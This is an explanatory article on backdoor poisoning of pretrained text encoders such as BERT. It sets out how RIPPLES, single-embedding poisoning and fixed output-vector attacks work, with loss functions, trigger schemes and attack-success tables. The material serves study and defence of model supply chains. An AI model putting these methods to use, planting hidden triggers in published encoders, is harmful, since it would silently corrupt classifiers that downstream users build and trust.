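# Backdoor poisoning of pretrained text encoders through their output embeddings

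## Text encoders, the classification token and backdoors

A text encoder is a neural network that turns text into vectors, which are lists of numbers. The best-known one is BERT, which Google researchers released in October 2018. Most people who need a text classifier download an encoder that somebody else has trained on a large body of text, attach a small classifier for a task such as flagging abusive comments or telling good reviews from bad, and train the combination on labelled examples.

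That habit lets an attacker plant a backdoor by tampering with an encoder before publishing it. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a particular word, phrase or style (the trigger) switches on. In one family of these attacks, the attacker alters only the encoder, making it produce one particular output vector whenever the trigger appears, so that a classifier built later puts all such texts in the same class.

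Generative models now get most of the attention, but encoders like BERT are still in ordinary use. BERT was still a common component of language-processing research in 2026, and developers have kept designing successors, including ModernBERT in 2024 and, since then, the Ettin family. Hugging Face's Transformers library still includes ready-made BERT classes for classifying texts, tagging words and answering questions, according to the *BERT* page of its 2026 documentation. Usage figures are harder to find. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) puts the downloads of the four most popular models in Hugging Face's public repository at over 250 million, but that total does not separate encoders from generative models or show how many downloads led to a classifier in service.

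### From a sentence to a class

A tokeniser cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, use a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens and put a special classification token, written [CLS], in front of every text. With a separator token at the end, the review "The service was slow." becomes seven tokens: [CLS], the four words, the full stop and the separator.

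Each token then gets a starting vector, the sum of three learned vectors: one for the token itself, one for its position, and one for whether it belongs to the first or second text of a pair. In the smaller of the two original BERT models, these vectors have 768 numbers each and pass through twelve transformer layers. For each token, a step in every layer called self-attention computes how much weight to give every other token, to the left and right, and mixes their vectors accordingly. A small network then transforms each result separately. The last layer outputs one vector per token, so seven in this example.

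The classification token, [CLS], has no meaning of its own, so anything its final vector contains about slow service must have come from the other six tokens through attention. This makes the [CLS] output a convenient summary of the text, and it also means that any single word in the text can influence that summary.

The last step is the classification head, usually a single linear layer. If v is the vector that the head receives, it computes

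scores = W·v + b

where W has one row of weights per class and b holds one constant per class. The class with the highest score wins. Suppose, with invented numbers and only three dimensions, that v = (0.9, −0.4, 0.2), that the row for "negative" is (1.0, −0.5, 0), that the row for "positive" is (−0.8, 0.6, 0.3), and that b is zero. The negative score is 0.9 + 0.2 = 1.1 and the positive score is −0.72 − 0.24 + 0.06 = −0.9. The softmax function, which converts scores to probabilities, gives "negative" about 88%.

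If we replace v with (−0.9, 0.4, 0.2) and change nothing else, the scores become −1.1 and 1.02, and the review is classified as positive with a probability of about 89%. The review's text is the same, but the head receives only v. Someone who controls v can therefore choose the class if they know W, but an attacker who publishes an encoder does not know which W a later user will end up with.

### Which vector the head receives

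The vector v is called the pooled vector because it condenses the vectors of all tokens into one. Libraries and models build it differently, and these differences determine whether a given attack works.

In the original paper the route is short. Devlin and colleagues feed the [CLS] output, which they call C, straight to the head's weights. The usual software inserts a further layer, the pooler:

v = tanh(W_p·C + b_p)

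The pooler is a linear layer followed by the tanh function, which squeezes every number into the range from −1 to 1. It comes with the encoder, already trained. AllenNLP's documentation for *bert_pooler* also treats the layer as part of the BERT model. The user then adds a head, which is a linear layer on top of v.

RoBERTa is a retrained variant of BERT, but its classifier in version 3.5.1 of Hugging Face's Transformers library loads the encoder without a pooler. The head passes the raw output of the first token (RoBERTa's equivalent of [CLS]) through a linear layer, a tanh and an output layer. The user trains these layers from random starting values. The code's description still mentions "a linear layer on top of the pooled output", so readers have to check the code itself to see what the classifier takes as input. According to a reply in the forum thread *What is the purpose of the additional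 dense layer in classification heads?*, RoBERTa's training included no classification task that could have trained a pooler, so the library's developers copied BERT's two-layer structure into the head instead.

Other designs replace the [CLS] vector with average pooling, which takes the mean of the output vectors over all tokens. The pooler in DeBERTa, a later relative of BERT, can use the GELU function instead of tanh. GELU has no upper limit and never falls below about −0.17.

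| Classifier | What the head receives | Possible values |
|---|---|---|
| BERT as first published | [CLS] output | not confined to −1 to 1 |
| BERT in the Transformers library | [CLS] output after the pretrained pooler | −1 to 1 |
| RoBERTa in the Transformers library (3.5.1) | raw first-token output | not confined to −1 to 1 |
| DeBERTa with a GELU pooler | [CLS] output after the pooler | above about −0.17 |
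| Average pooling | mean over all token outputs | not confined to −1 to 1 |

An attack has to target the vector in the middle column. If the attacker forces the [CLS] output itself to a constant for every triggered text, a BERT pooler and the fresh first layer of a RoBERTa head will both produce a constant output too, so the triggered texts end up together in one class. Pushing only the pooler's output close to 1 or −1 still lets the [CLS] output vary a good deal, because tanh flattens out at its ends (an input of 2 gives 0.96 and an input of 5 gives 0.9999). That variation reaches any classifier that skips the pooler.

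Average pooling weakens the attack in another way. If only the [CLS] output of the seven-token review changes, the average changes by one-seventh as much. In a 200-token text, it changes by 1/200 as much. A trigger may change the other tokens' outputs too, since all the tokens pass through the same layers. Some users also join the [CLS] vectors of the last four layers into one input, as a participant in the forum thread reports doing by default. An attack that targets only the last layer determines a quarter of that input.

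### Pretraining, fine-tuning and frozen encoders

Pretraining is the expensive first stage, and it needs no human labels. Devlin and colleagues trained BERT on about 3.3 billion words from books and English Wikipedia with two exercises. In the first, the training program picks 15% of the tokens and hides most of them, and the network predicts the originals from the context on both sides. In the second, the network receives two passages and predicts whether the second followed the first, which is true half the time. This next-sentence exercise uses the [CLS] output and trains the pooler. According to Hugging Face's *RoBERTa*, that model's developers removed the next-sentence exercise.

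In fine-tuning, the user attaches a new head to the encoder and trains both on labelled examples. For two classes, the head's weight matrix W has only 2 × 768 = 1,536 weights, while the smaller BERT has 110 million parameters. Devlin and colleagues say that anyone starting from the pretrained model can reproduce all of their results in at most an hour on one of Google's cloud processors, or in a few hours on an ordinary graphics processor.

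To save compute, the user can instead freeze the encoder, run every text through it once, store the vectors, and train only a model on top. Devlin and colleagues tried this on one task, marking the names of people and places in news text, and came within 0.3 points of full fine-tuning (96.1 against 96.4 on F1, a score that combines precision and recall). They got that score by joining the outputs of the last four layers and putting a sizeable recurrent network on top; the last layer alone scored 94.9. The task also labels individual words, so the result is weak evidence about classifying whole texts from [CLS]. In a footnote they warn that C "is not a meaningful sentence representation without fine-tuning", and the forum participants suggest averaging the token vectors to get a general-purpose one.

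If the user freezes the encoder and trains only a new head, a text containing the trigger still gets exactly the vector that the attacker built in. Fine-tuning changes the encoder's weights and may change that vector. But the user's examples almost certainly lack the trigger, so training on them doesn't directly penalise the behaviour attached to it. Only experiments can show how much of the backdoor remains after fine-tuning.

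### Backdoors and adversarial examples

In *Backdoor Learning for NLP*, Omar (2023) defines the attacker's aim by comparing a clean classifier, F, with a backdoored one, F_b. F_b should give the same answer as F on ordinary inputs and the attacker's answer on inputs that carry the trigger. Real backdoors meet the first condition approximately. That condition makes a backdoor hard to notice because the held-out texts a user checks the model on don't contain the trigger.

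Omar reproduces a case from sentiment analysis. A model based on BERT rated a scathing film review as negative with 91% confidence. With one ordinary noun inserted, it rated the same review as positive with 95% confidence. The attackers had inserted that noun into some of the negative training reviews and labelled them positive. This method requires knowing the victim's task and labels.

An adversarial example can look the same as a backdoor attack from the outside, since in both cases a small change to the text produces a wrong answer. The maker of an adversarial example leaves the model alone and searches, usually afresh for each input, for a change that exploits a mistake the model already makes. A backdoor requires tampering before or during training, but the same trigger then works on many inputs. Replacing a suspect encoder with a copy from a trustworthy source removes any backdoor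 in it but doesn't protect against adversarial examples, which also work on models nobody has tampered with. A clean copy also helps with diagnosis. If a suspicious word changes the output of a classifier built on the clean encoder just as readily, the cause is probably an ordinary weakness rather than a backdoor.

### Three attackers

"Poisoning" covers attacks by people with very different powers. The weakest attackers can only add examples to someone else's training data, for instance by posting text where a web crawler will collect it. The victim chooses the model and the training procedure, so the attacker can't be sure the examples will have the intended effect.

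A second attacker trains a clean encoder further on poisoned text, using a loss function the attacker designed, and publishes the result. Omar describes this as the setting of most advanced backdoor research, in which the attacker uploads the model to a public repository and the victim downloads it and retrains it for their own task. The third attacker does no training and instead edits the numbers in the weights file, for example the stored vector of a single token.

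Fendley and colleagues call the first approach data poisoning and use "model poisoning" for any attack that alters the training procedure. They complain that researchers conflate the two, with some using "poisoning" only for tampered data and others using it for the delivery of a tampered model. Direct editing fits neither term well because it involves no training procedure, and their review excluded attacks on already trained models. "Weight poisoning" is more useful here because it covers both retrained and edited encoders.

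Most attacks on the pooled vector assume the second attacker because they require changing the loss. To tie a trigger to a fixed target vector, the attacker adds a term that measures the distance between the encoder's output and that vector, and only the person running the training can do this. Papers often call these attacks data poisoning because the retraining uses doctored text. That label can mislead defenders, since a user may inspect all their own training examples and find nothing when the backdoor was already in the weights they received.

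### Attack success rate and clean accuracy

Researchers judge a backdoor by two numbers. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary test inputs that the classifier gets right. The attack success rate, or ASR, is the share of triggered inputs that it assigns to the attacker's class. For N triggered test texts, Fendley and colleagues' definition for an attack with a chosen class comes to

ASR = (number of triggered texts assigned to the attacker's class) / N

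In a hypothetical test set of 500 negative and 500 positive reviews, an attacker wants the trigger to make the classifier output "positive". A classifier without the backdoor labels 465 of each correctly, so its accuracy is 93%. The backdoored classifier labels 920 of the 1,000 correctly, a clean accuracy of 92%, and few users would be suspicious of the one-point difference. The tester then inserts the trigger into the 500 negative reviews. If the backdoored classifier labels 480 of them positive, the attack success rate (ASR) is 96%.

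The attack success rate (ASR) depends strongly on which texts receive the trigger. The clean classifier already labels 35 of the 500 negative reviews positive, so a trigger that does nothing scores 7%. If the tester had added the same trigger to all 1,000 reviews, it would have scored 50%, because the 465 positive reviews that the classifier already labels positive would also have counted as successes. An ASR is only informative if the triggered texts come from classes other than the target and the same trigger's score on a clean model is reported alongside it.

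Clean accuracy is also limited, as Omar points out, because it is a single figure for all classes and doesn't account for their sizes. If 95% of messages are legitimate, a filter that passes everything is 95% accurate.

For a published encoder, it also matters when the ASR is measured. Fendley and colleagues define persistence as the ASR after the poisoned model has been fine-tuned, defended or moved to a new task. Of the 65 papers in their review, 23 deal with persistence through fine-tuning and 20 with persistence across tasks. An attack on an encoder must persist through both changes to harm anyone who fine-tunes the model for a task the attacker did not foresee.

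## Backdoors built for a known classification task

Attacks on the pooled vector developed from two earlier methods, published in 2020 and 2021. Both change the trigger word's stored vector and tie the trigger to a particular label, such as "positive" or "not spam", so the attacker has to know at least roughly what the victim will use the model for.

### Input embeddings and output embeddings

Researchers use the word "embedding" for two things. An input embedding is the vector of a single token. BERT stores its input embeddings in a table with one row for each token in its vocabulary, and it uses the same row whenever that token occurs, whatever the surrounding text. An output embedding is the vector that the encoder computes for a whole text, such as the pooled vector.

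An attacker can overwrite a token's row in the input embedding table, and the change affects only texts that contain that token. Output embeddings have no such row, so the attacker has to change the weights that produce them. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models*, an August 2026 overview, lists embeddings and output representations as separate points of attack.

### RIPPLES and the fine-tuning problem

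In *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*, Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020) considered a user who downloads weights and fine-tunes them on clean data. The obvious attack inserts the trigger into half of a set of labelled texts, relabels those texts as the target class, and trains on the result. This training minimises a poisoning loss, L_P, which is low when the model assigns triggered texts to the target class. They call this baseline BadNet, after a 2017 attack on image classifiers. However, the user's fine-tuning minimises a different loss, L_FT, and may overwrite the backdoor. The poisoning can also reduce the model's accuracy on clean text.

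What the attacker wants is a low poisoning loss after fine-tuning:

θ_P = argmin L_P(FT(θ))

Here θ stands for the published weights and FT(θ) for the weights that the user's fine-tuning turns them into. Solving this exactly would mean solving the fine-tuning problem again for every candidate θ, so Kurita and colleagues look only at the first fine-tuning step. The gradient of a loss, written ∇, records how fast the loss rises as each weight increases, and a training step moves the weights a short distance against it. With step size η, one fine-tuning step changes the poisoning loss by roughly

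−η · (∇L_P · ∇L_FT)

The expression in brackets is an inner product: multiply the two gradients entry by entry and add up the results. If it is negative, the user's step raises L_P and weakens the backdoor. The attacker therefore minimises

L_P(θ) + λ · max(0, −∇L_P(θ) · ∇L_FT(θ))

where λ sets the strength of the penalty (0.1 in most of the experiments).

A hypothetical model with only two weights might have the gradients ∇L_P = (2, −1) and ∇L_FT = (−1, 1), whose inner product is −2 − 1 = −3. With η = 0.01, a fine-tuning step changes the weights by +0.01 and −0.01, and L_P rises by about 0.02 + 0.01 = 0.03. The penalty term is max(0, 3) = 3, which adds 0.3 to the attacker's loss when λ = 0.1. At other weights, the gradients might be (2, 1) and (−1, 3). Their inner product is −2 + 3 = 1, so the next fine-tuning step lowers L_P by about 0.01 and the penalty is zero. The penalty therefore pushes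 the attacker's training towards weights where the user's next fine-tuning step does not weaken the backdoor.

The method, called Restricted Inner Product Poison Learning (RIPPLe), accounts for only one step of fine-tuning, which usually takes hundreds or thousands. The approximation also gets worse as the step size grows. The attacker needs labelled texts to compute the gradient of the fine-tuning loss, ∇L_FT. An attacker who lacks the victim's dataset has to estimate this gradient from a similar dataset.

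### Embedding surgery

The second half of the method modifies the input embeddings. A rare trigger word hardly ever appears in the user's training texts, so fine-tuning barely changes its row in the embedding table, and whatever the attacker writes there is likely to stay.

Kurita and colleagues fit a simple classifier to word counts, which gives each word a weight for the target class. They adjust the weights in favour of frequent words, which they expect to transfer better between kinds of text, and pick the top ten. Then they average these words' vectors from a model fine-tuned on clean data and write the average into the trigger's row of the embedding matrix. RIPPLe training starts with this embedding in place, and the combined method is called RIPPLES.

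The chosen words depend heavily on the attacker's data. The procedure picked "great", "excellent" and "wonderful" from IMDb film reviews, but also "7", presumably because reviewers give marks out of ten. For the "not spam" class, it picked "enron" and "vince" from the Enron company's emails, and "language" and "linguistics" from Lingspam, another spam dataset.

Surgery has little effect without the gradient penalty. In a test on film reviews with a high learning rate, surgery alone gave an ASR of 38.6% and RIPPLe alone 50.5%, while RIPPLES reached 63.1%. When surgery was done after RIPPLe training instead of before, the ASR was only 34.9%.

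### How well RIPPLES worked

The main experiments used the smaller BERT model and its [CLS] output. The triggers were five rare letter strings, with more inserted per text in datasets whose texts were typically longer: one in each SST-2 film-review sentence, three in each OffensEval post and 30 in each Enron email. Kurita and colleagues report a "label flip rate", the ASR measured only on texts from outside the target class. The clean score is accuracy for SST-2 and macro F1 (the F1 score averaged over the classes) for the other two datasets.

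| Victim's dataset | Attacker's dataset | ASR (%) | Clean score | Clean score without poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (sentiment) | SST-2 | 100 | 92.3 | 92.9 |
| SST-2 | IMDb | 100 | 92.2 | 92.9 |
| SST-2 | Yelp | 100 | 92.3 | 92.9 |
| SST-2 | Amazon | 100 | 92.4 | 92.9 |
| OffensEval (toxicity) | OffensEval | 100 | 79.3 | 80.2 |
| OffensEval | Jigsaw | 96.7 | 80.7 | 80.2 |
| OffensEval | Twitter | 100 | 80.9 | 80.2 |
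| Enron (spam) | Enron | 57.8 | 98.8 | 99.0 |
| Enron | Lingspam | 60.5 | 68.8 | 99.0 |

The sentiment results make RIPPLES look slightly better than it is, because plain BadNet also reached 100% ASR on SST-2 in three of the four cases, with clean accuracy between 90.8% and 91.5%. The exception was IMDb, where BadNet had an ASR of only 14.5% and reduced clean accuracy to 83.1%. RIPPLES has a clearer advantage on toxicity, where it reached 96.7% against BadNet's 74.2% with Jigsaw as the attacker's dataset.

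Spam detection was harder to backdoor than the other tasks. Kurita and colleagues suspect that spam emails contain so many obvious signs of spam that a trigger cannot easily outweigh them. When the attacker used Lingspam as the dataset, the model's score on clean data fell by 30 points, a drop that users would notice.

The results also depend on how the victim fine-tunes. Raising the learning rate from 0.00002 to 0.00005 cut the ASR on SST-2 from 100% to 65.0%, while reducing the batch size from 32 to 8 left it at 99.7%. With both changes, RIPPLES had an ASR between 50.0% and 63.1%, depending on the attacker's dataset. On XLNet, another pretrained transformer, the ASR was between 28.3% and 40.2% under the same settings. Aggressive fine-tuning also lowered accuracy, by two points even for the unpoisoned BERT. Poisoning at the higher learning rate did not usefully restore the backdoor's strength.

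### Changing a single word vector

RIPPLES retrains the whole model. In *Be Careful about Poisoned Word Embeddings*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2021) showed that changing one row of the input embedding table can be enough to plant a backdoor. Their method, embedding poisoning, starts from a trained classifier. The attacker inserts the trigger into a batch of texts, measures how far the classifier is from assigning them all to the target class, and uses the gradient to adjust only the trigger's vector. After each step, the attacker rescales the vector to its original length so that its size doesn't stand out. In BERT-base, this changes 768 of the 110 million parameters.

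A text without the trigger doesn't use the altered row, so the classifier's output on it is unchanged. Yang and colleagues therefore don't need a loss term to protect clean accuracy or texts from the victim's task. In the version they call data-free, they insert the trigger into passages from WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles.

The next table gives their ASR (%) on finished sentiment classifiers built on BERT. Each column is a victim's classifier, and each row is a source of texts for the attacker.

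| Attacker's texts | SST-2 | IMDb | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same dataset as the victim | 100 | 99.24 | 100 |
| SST-2 | (same) | 95.86 | 73.11 |
| IMDb | 100 | (same) | 99.98 |
| Amazon | 100 | 98.74 | (same) |
| WikiText-103 | 100 | 98.61 | 99.94 |

Clean accuracy stayed at 92.55% on SST-2 and fell from 93.58% to 93.57% on IMDb and from 97.03% to 97.00% on Amazon. These small drops presumably occurred because a few real reviews contain the trigger's token. BadNet training on WikiText cut accuracy on IMDb to 50.08%, no better than guessing. The single-vector method also reached 100% attack success on two tasks that involve classifying the relation between two sentences. On a five-class version of SST, five triggers, each assigned its own class, all came close to 100%.

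The "data-free" attack does not use the victim's texts, but it still needs a classifier already trained for the victim's task, because it works by checking whether the classifier outputs the target class. An encoder alone does not output classes. Yang and colleagues tested only the version that uses labelled reviews in the case where the victim fine-tunes the model again. Its ASR was at least 98.33% in all four combinations of SST-2 and IMDb.

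Other researchers have since reused the idea. *Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning by Rare Embeddings and Gradient Ensembling* (2022) applies it to federated learning, in which many participants train a shared model. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) describes EmbedX, an attack that first optimises a vector that triggers the behaviour and then moves the vectors of real tokens towards it. When an attack is concentrated in the word vectors, defenders can target them for repair. *Fine-mixing* (2022), a defence that includes a purification step for word vectors, cut one such attack's success rate from 99.98% to 15.40%, though accuracy fell by nine points.

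### When the task or the text length changes

The lowest ASR in the table above, 73.11%, comes from preparing the trigger on SST-2 and using it on Amazon reviews. Yang and colleagues attribute this to text length, since SST-2 training texts average 10 words and Amazon reviews 79. They tested this by varying the length of the Wikipedia passages. Triggers prepared on passages of under 50 words worked on SST-2 but did poorly on IMDb and Amazon, while passages of over 200 words raised the ASR on both above 90%. This is probably because a vector tuned on short texts isn't optimized to outweigh many other words. But length can't be the whole explanation, because the trigger prepared on SST-2 reached 95.86% on IMDb, where reviews average about 230 words.

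Fine-tuning on a different dataset is a harder test, and the evidence conflicts. When Yang and colleagues poisoned a model on SST-2 and fine-tuned it on clean IMDb reviews, RIPPLES had an ASR of 98.21% and their own method had 98.33%. Cui, Yuan and colleagues tested the same pair of datasets in *A Unified Evaluation of Textual Backdoor Learning* (2022) and got 16.81% and 20.18%, respectively. Both attacks reached 100% from IMDb to SST-2.

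Cui and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning on a larger dataset erases most backdoors planted with a smaller one. That may also explain the disagreement, since their version of SST-2 has 6,920 training examples, less than a third as many as IMDb, while Yang's team used a version with about 61,000, well over twice as many. RIPPLES lowered accuracy on IMDb by nearly five points in the tests by Yang's team, whereas in the re-test the model kept 93.04% accuracy and lost the backdoor. Another re-test, *Expose Backdoors on the Way* (2022), found ASRs above 98% for both attacks after clean fine-tuning, but it lists IMDb and Yelp as the poisoned datasets, and both consist of long reviews. A trigger prepared on many long texts will probably survive, but the 98% figures look optimistic for one prepared on a small set of short texts.

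These tests all keep the same kind of task. A backdoor built for sentiment classification is tested on sentiment classification, where "positive" means the same thing to attacker and victim. Cui and colleagues therefore classify RIPPLES and embedding poisoning as attacks that release a model already fine-tuned for a task, separate from attacks on general-purpose encoders. If someone downloads an encoder poisoned towards "positive" and trains it to sort customer emails into billing, delivery and returns, the attacker's class no longer exists. The trigger might still push emails towards one of the three classes, but the method doesn't determine which one, or whether this happens at all.

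Shen, Ji and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Pre-trained Models Can Transfer to All*, call this lack of prior knowledge about the downstream task the key limitation of earlier attacks. They tied the trigger to a fixed output vector instead of a label. In their own comparison, this attack needed fewer trigger insertions than RIPPLES in most cases.

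## Tying a trigger to a fixed output vector

Shen and colleagues attack an encoder without knowing the downstream task. They pick a vector V in advance, which they call a predefined output representation (POR), and train the encoder to output V for [CLS] whenever the trigger appears. Any head that reads this output then gives all triggered texts the same class.

### Training against a frozen clean copy

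The attacker makes two copies of a clean pretrained encoder, freezes one and trains the other. The training texts need no labels, because the frozen copy's outputs serve as the correct answers. Shen and colleagues took the texts from WikiText-103, the collection of Wikipedia articles that Yang's team also used, and left 100,000 passages clean. For each of nine triggers, they took another 20,000 passages and inserted it at five random positions in each, for a total of 280,000 texts.

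On a clean text, the trainable copy has to match the frozen copy at every token. If T_i is the trainable copy's output vector for token i and T′_i is the frozen copy's, the loss is

L_clean = Σ_i MSE(T_i, T′_i)

MSE, the mean squared error, is the average of the squared differences between corresponding numbers in the two vectors. This loss is zero at first because the two copies start out identical. It rises only if the poisoning changes the trainable copy's output for clean text.

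On a triggered text, the [CLS] output has to move to V, while every other token still has to match the frozen copy:

L_trigger = MSE(T_[CLS], V) + Σ_(i ≠ [CLS]) MSE(T_i, T′_i)

Suppose the [CLS] output has only four numbers, currently (0.5, −0.2, 0.8, 0.1), and V = (1, 1, 1, 1). The squared differences are 0.25, 1.44, 0.04 and 0.81, so the first term is their mean, 2.54 / 4 = 0.635. Training moves this term towards zero for all texts that contain the trigger.

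Without the clean loss, an encoder could bring the first term to zero by outputting V for every text, which would make it useless. Shen and colleagues say that the [CLS] output for clean text does turn into V when they leave this loss out. Matching the other tokens keeps the encoder usable for tasks that label individual words. After training, the attacker discards the frozen copy. The poisoned encoder has the same layers and number of weights as a clean one.

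Shen and colleagues don't make it entirely clear which vector they fix. Their formula refers to the [CLS] output, but they describe the output space as a hypercube and build V only from 1s and −1s. That better fits the output of BERT's pooler, whose values lie between −1 and 1. The difference matters for classifiers that skip the pooler.

In *Patronus*, Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2025) measured how completely a trigger overrides the rest of the text. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles. In a clean BERT, inserting a trigger barely changed a text's output (a similarity of 0.97), and two triggered texts were about as similar as two clean ones (0.65 against 0.64). In a poisoned BERT, the similarity between two triggered texts was 0.99, and the similarity between clean and triggered texts fell to 0.08. Clean texts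 still differed about as much as before (0.69).

### Why the class is unknown in advance

V doesn't belong to any class until somebody trains a head. The head's final weights W and constants b depend on the user's data, the random starting values and the course of the training, so one user's classifier may label V "spam" while another's labels it "not spam".

Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2021) developed a similar attack called NeuBA in *Red Alarm for Pre-trained Models*. When they fine-tuned the same poisoned BERT with five random seeds on each task, the label that a trigger produced varied with the seed, although in most cases the trigger produced that label nearly 100% of the time.

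The attacker therefore learns which class a trigger produces only by observing a finished classifier. That is enough for an untargeted attack, which only has to cause a misclassification, because any trigger works on texts whose true class differs from the one it produces. A targeted attack succeeds only if one of the planted triggers happens to produce the class the attacker wants.

Researchers also have to identify each trigger's class before they can calculate an attack success rate (ASR). The NeuBA experiments used the classifier's prediction for an input containing only the trigger. However, Du, Li and colleagues (2023) found in *UOR* that this prediction does not always match the one for ordinary texts containing the trigger, so they inserted the trigger into random texts instead.

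### Opposite vectors

An attacker can improve the odds of reaching a particular class by planting several triggers, each tied to its own output vector. For two triggers, Shen and colleagues use V and −V.

To see why, suppose the head has two classes, A and B. Subtracting B's weights and constant from A's gives a single weight vector w and constant b. For an output vector v, the head chooses A if w·v + b is positive and B if it is negative. An ideal partner for V would exactly reverse V's score. The attacker can't change w or b, but −V at least reverses the sign of w·V, leaving b unchanged.

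Let w = (0.6, −0.2, 0.3, 0.1) and V = (1, 1, 1, 1), so that w·V = 0.8.

| b | Score for V | Score for −V | Classes reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.8 + 0.1 = 0.9 | −0.8 + 0.1 = −0.7 | A and B |
| 0.9 | 0.8 + 0.9 = 1.7 | −0.8 + 0.9 = 0.1 | A only |

The triggers tied to V and −V land in opposite classes whenever |w·V| is larger than |b|. If |b| is larger, both land in the class that b favours, and the attacker can't use either one to push text into the other class.

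A small w·V causes the same problem. With w = (0.6, −0.5, 0.3, −0.3), the weights nearly cancel and w·V is only 0.1. If b is 0.2, V and −V score 0.3 and 0.1, so both land in class A. A vector with a different pattern of signs, (1, −1, 1, −1), gives w·V = 1.7. With the same b, it and its opposite score 1.9 and −1.5, which reaches both classes. The attacker doesn't know w and can't tell which pattern will work, so it helps to plant several.

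If there are more than two classes and all the constants are zero, the class that scores highest for V scores lowest for −V. The two triggers therefore reach different classes, but the class V reaches does not determine which of the others −V reaches. Fine-tuning adds uncertainty because the encoder may no longer output exactly V for a triggered text.

A backdoor that an attacker ties to a label can also act like a fixed vector when the task changes. In *The Ripple Effect*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2025) poisoned encoders for sentiment classification, froze them and trained new heads for unrelated tasks. With one trigger for "negative", a classifier that sorts encyclopedia entries into 14 classes put 99.88% of triggered texts under "animal". On a grammatical acceptability task, a trigger for "positive" mostly led to "acceptable" and a trigger for "negative" to "unacceptable". On a gender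 classification task, both led mainly to "female", much as V and −V lead to the same class when b is large. The paper describes these results as unwanted side effects that could alert a user, whereas a fixed-vector attacker aims to produce them.

### Two ways of spacing the vectors

Shen and colleagues tested two sets of vectors for tasks with many classes. In both sets, each vector consists of equal-sized blocks, and each block contains either all 1s or all −1s.

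The first vector in the first set, POR-1, is −1 throughout. Each later vector changes the next block to 1s, until every block contains 1s. Dividing BERT's 768 numbers into eight blocks of 96 therefore gives nine vectors. The other set, POR-2, uses every combination of signs across the blocks, so three blocks of 256 numbers give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 vectors. The conference slides by Shen and colleagues show the three-block versions of both sets on a cube. POR-1 occupies four corners, on a path along the edges from one corner to the opposite one, while POR-2 occupies all eight.

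They then measured class coverage, the share of a task's classes that at least one trigger reaches, averaged over ten rounds of poisoning and fine-tuning.

| Task | Classes | POR-1, nine triggers | POR-2, eight triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGNews (news topics) | 4 | 75% | 95% |
| Subjects | 4 | 77.5% | 90% |
| YouTube | 9 | 45.6% | 67.8% |

POR-2 reached more classes than POR-1 with one fewer trigger, probably because of how its vectors are arranged. The POR-2 vectors form four pairs of exact opposites, whereas POR-1 has only one such pair, at the two ends of the staircase. Neighbouring vectors in POR-1 also differ in only 96 numbers, compared with 256 in POR-2, so they are more likely to fall in the same class.

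On YouTube, these percentages mean the attacker could reach about four of the nine classes with POR-1 and about six with POR-2. Eight triggers can't cover all nine classes. When Shen and colleagues roughly doubled the number of triggers, to 17 for POR-1 and 16 for POR-2, coverage rose to 58% and 82%. An attacker who wanted one particular class would still have missed it about one time in six with POR-2.

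The choice of vector also affects how effective a trigger is. Shen and colleagues combined three triggers with three vectors (all −1, all 1, and half −1 and half 1) and fine-tuned each of the nine resulting encoders ten times. Changing the vector made a significant difference more often than changing the trigger. They used a lenient significance threshold of 0.1 and made many comparisons, so this is only moderate evidence.

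### Comparison with RIPPLES

Shen and colleagues mostly report the smallest number of trigger insertions needed to change the classifier's answer, because a single insertion often fails in a long text. To compare their method with RIPPLES, they trained five encoders with each, using one trigger per encoder, and prepared RIPPLES on SST-2 film reviews. The table shows the average number of insertions each attack needed, with datasets ordered from shortest to longest texts.

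| Victim's dataset | Fixed vector | RIPPLES |
|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Twitter (abuse) | 1.14 | 6.27 |
| OffensEval (abuse) | 1.00 | 1.95 |
| Amazon (sentiment) | 1.30 | 2.35 |
| Jigsaw (abuse) | 1.54 | 2.33 |
| Yelp (sentiment) | 1.29 | 3.27 |
| IMDb (sentiment) | 1.53 | 4.03 |
| Enron (spam) | 5.02 | 9.30 |
| Lingspam (spam) | 6.17 | 8.85 |

The two methods tied on SST-2, where the RIPPLES attacker had the advantage of knowing the task, and the fixed vector needed fewer insertions on every other dataset. Part of the gap on long reviews may come from preparing RIPPLES on short ones, a mismatch that also weakened embedding poisoning in tests by Yang's team. Length doesn't explain the result on Twitter, where the texts are short. Spam was the hardest task for both methods, as in the original RIPPLES experiments.

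Du and colleagues later tested RIPPLES in the same way, preparing it on SST-2 and fine-tuning on other datasets. Its ASR was 97.50% on OffensEval but only 22.04% on Twitter. On IMDb it was 50.26%, about halfway between the conflicting results of the two earlier tests.

### Average pooling, named entities and other encoders

To attack classifiers that use average pooling, Shen and colleagues trained the encoder to move the average of the token outputs to the target vector. On Amazon reviews, the two triggers they tested needed a mean of 1.29 and 1.00 insertions. They also trained one encoder to attack both kinds of classifier, using one trigger for the average (1.41 insertions) and the other for [CLS] (1.68). An attacker can therefore prepare for either kind by also targeting the average during training, but the experiment doesn't show that an attack on [CLS] alone would work on a classifier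 that uses the average.

Named entity recognition, which marks names of people, places and organisations, uses the output of every token, so Shen and colleagues replaced all the outputs in triggered texts for this task. The fine-tuned classifier's accuracy on names fell from 98.47% to 0% with one trigger and to 0.05% with the other. Its accuracy on the whole test set fell only from 99.71% to 73.13%, because most words in a news text aren't names and the classifier now labelled nearly everything as "not a name".

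The next table gives the results for five other encoders after fine-tuning on Amazon reviews. The target was the all −1 vector for one trigger and the all 1 vector for the other.

| Encoder | Insertions, all −1 | Insertions, all 1 | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| XLNet | 1.00 | 1.17 | 94.70% |
| BART | 1.03 | 1.99 | 95.85% |
| RoBERTa | 1.62 | 3.13 | 94.80% |
| DeBERTa | 2.65 | 2.19 | 95.75% |
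| ALBERT | 1.75 | 1.08 | 93.50% |

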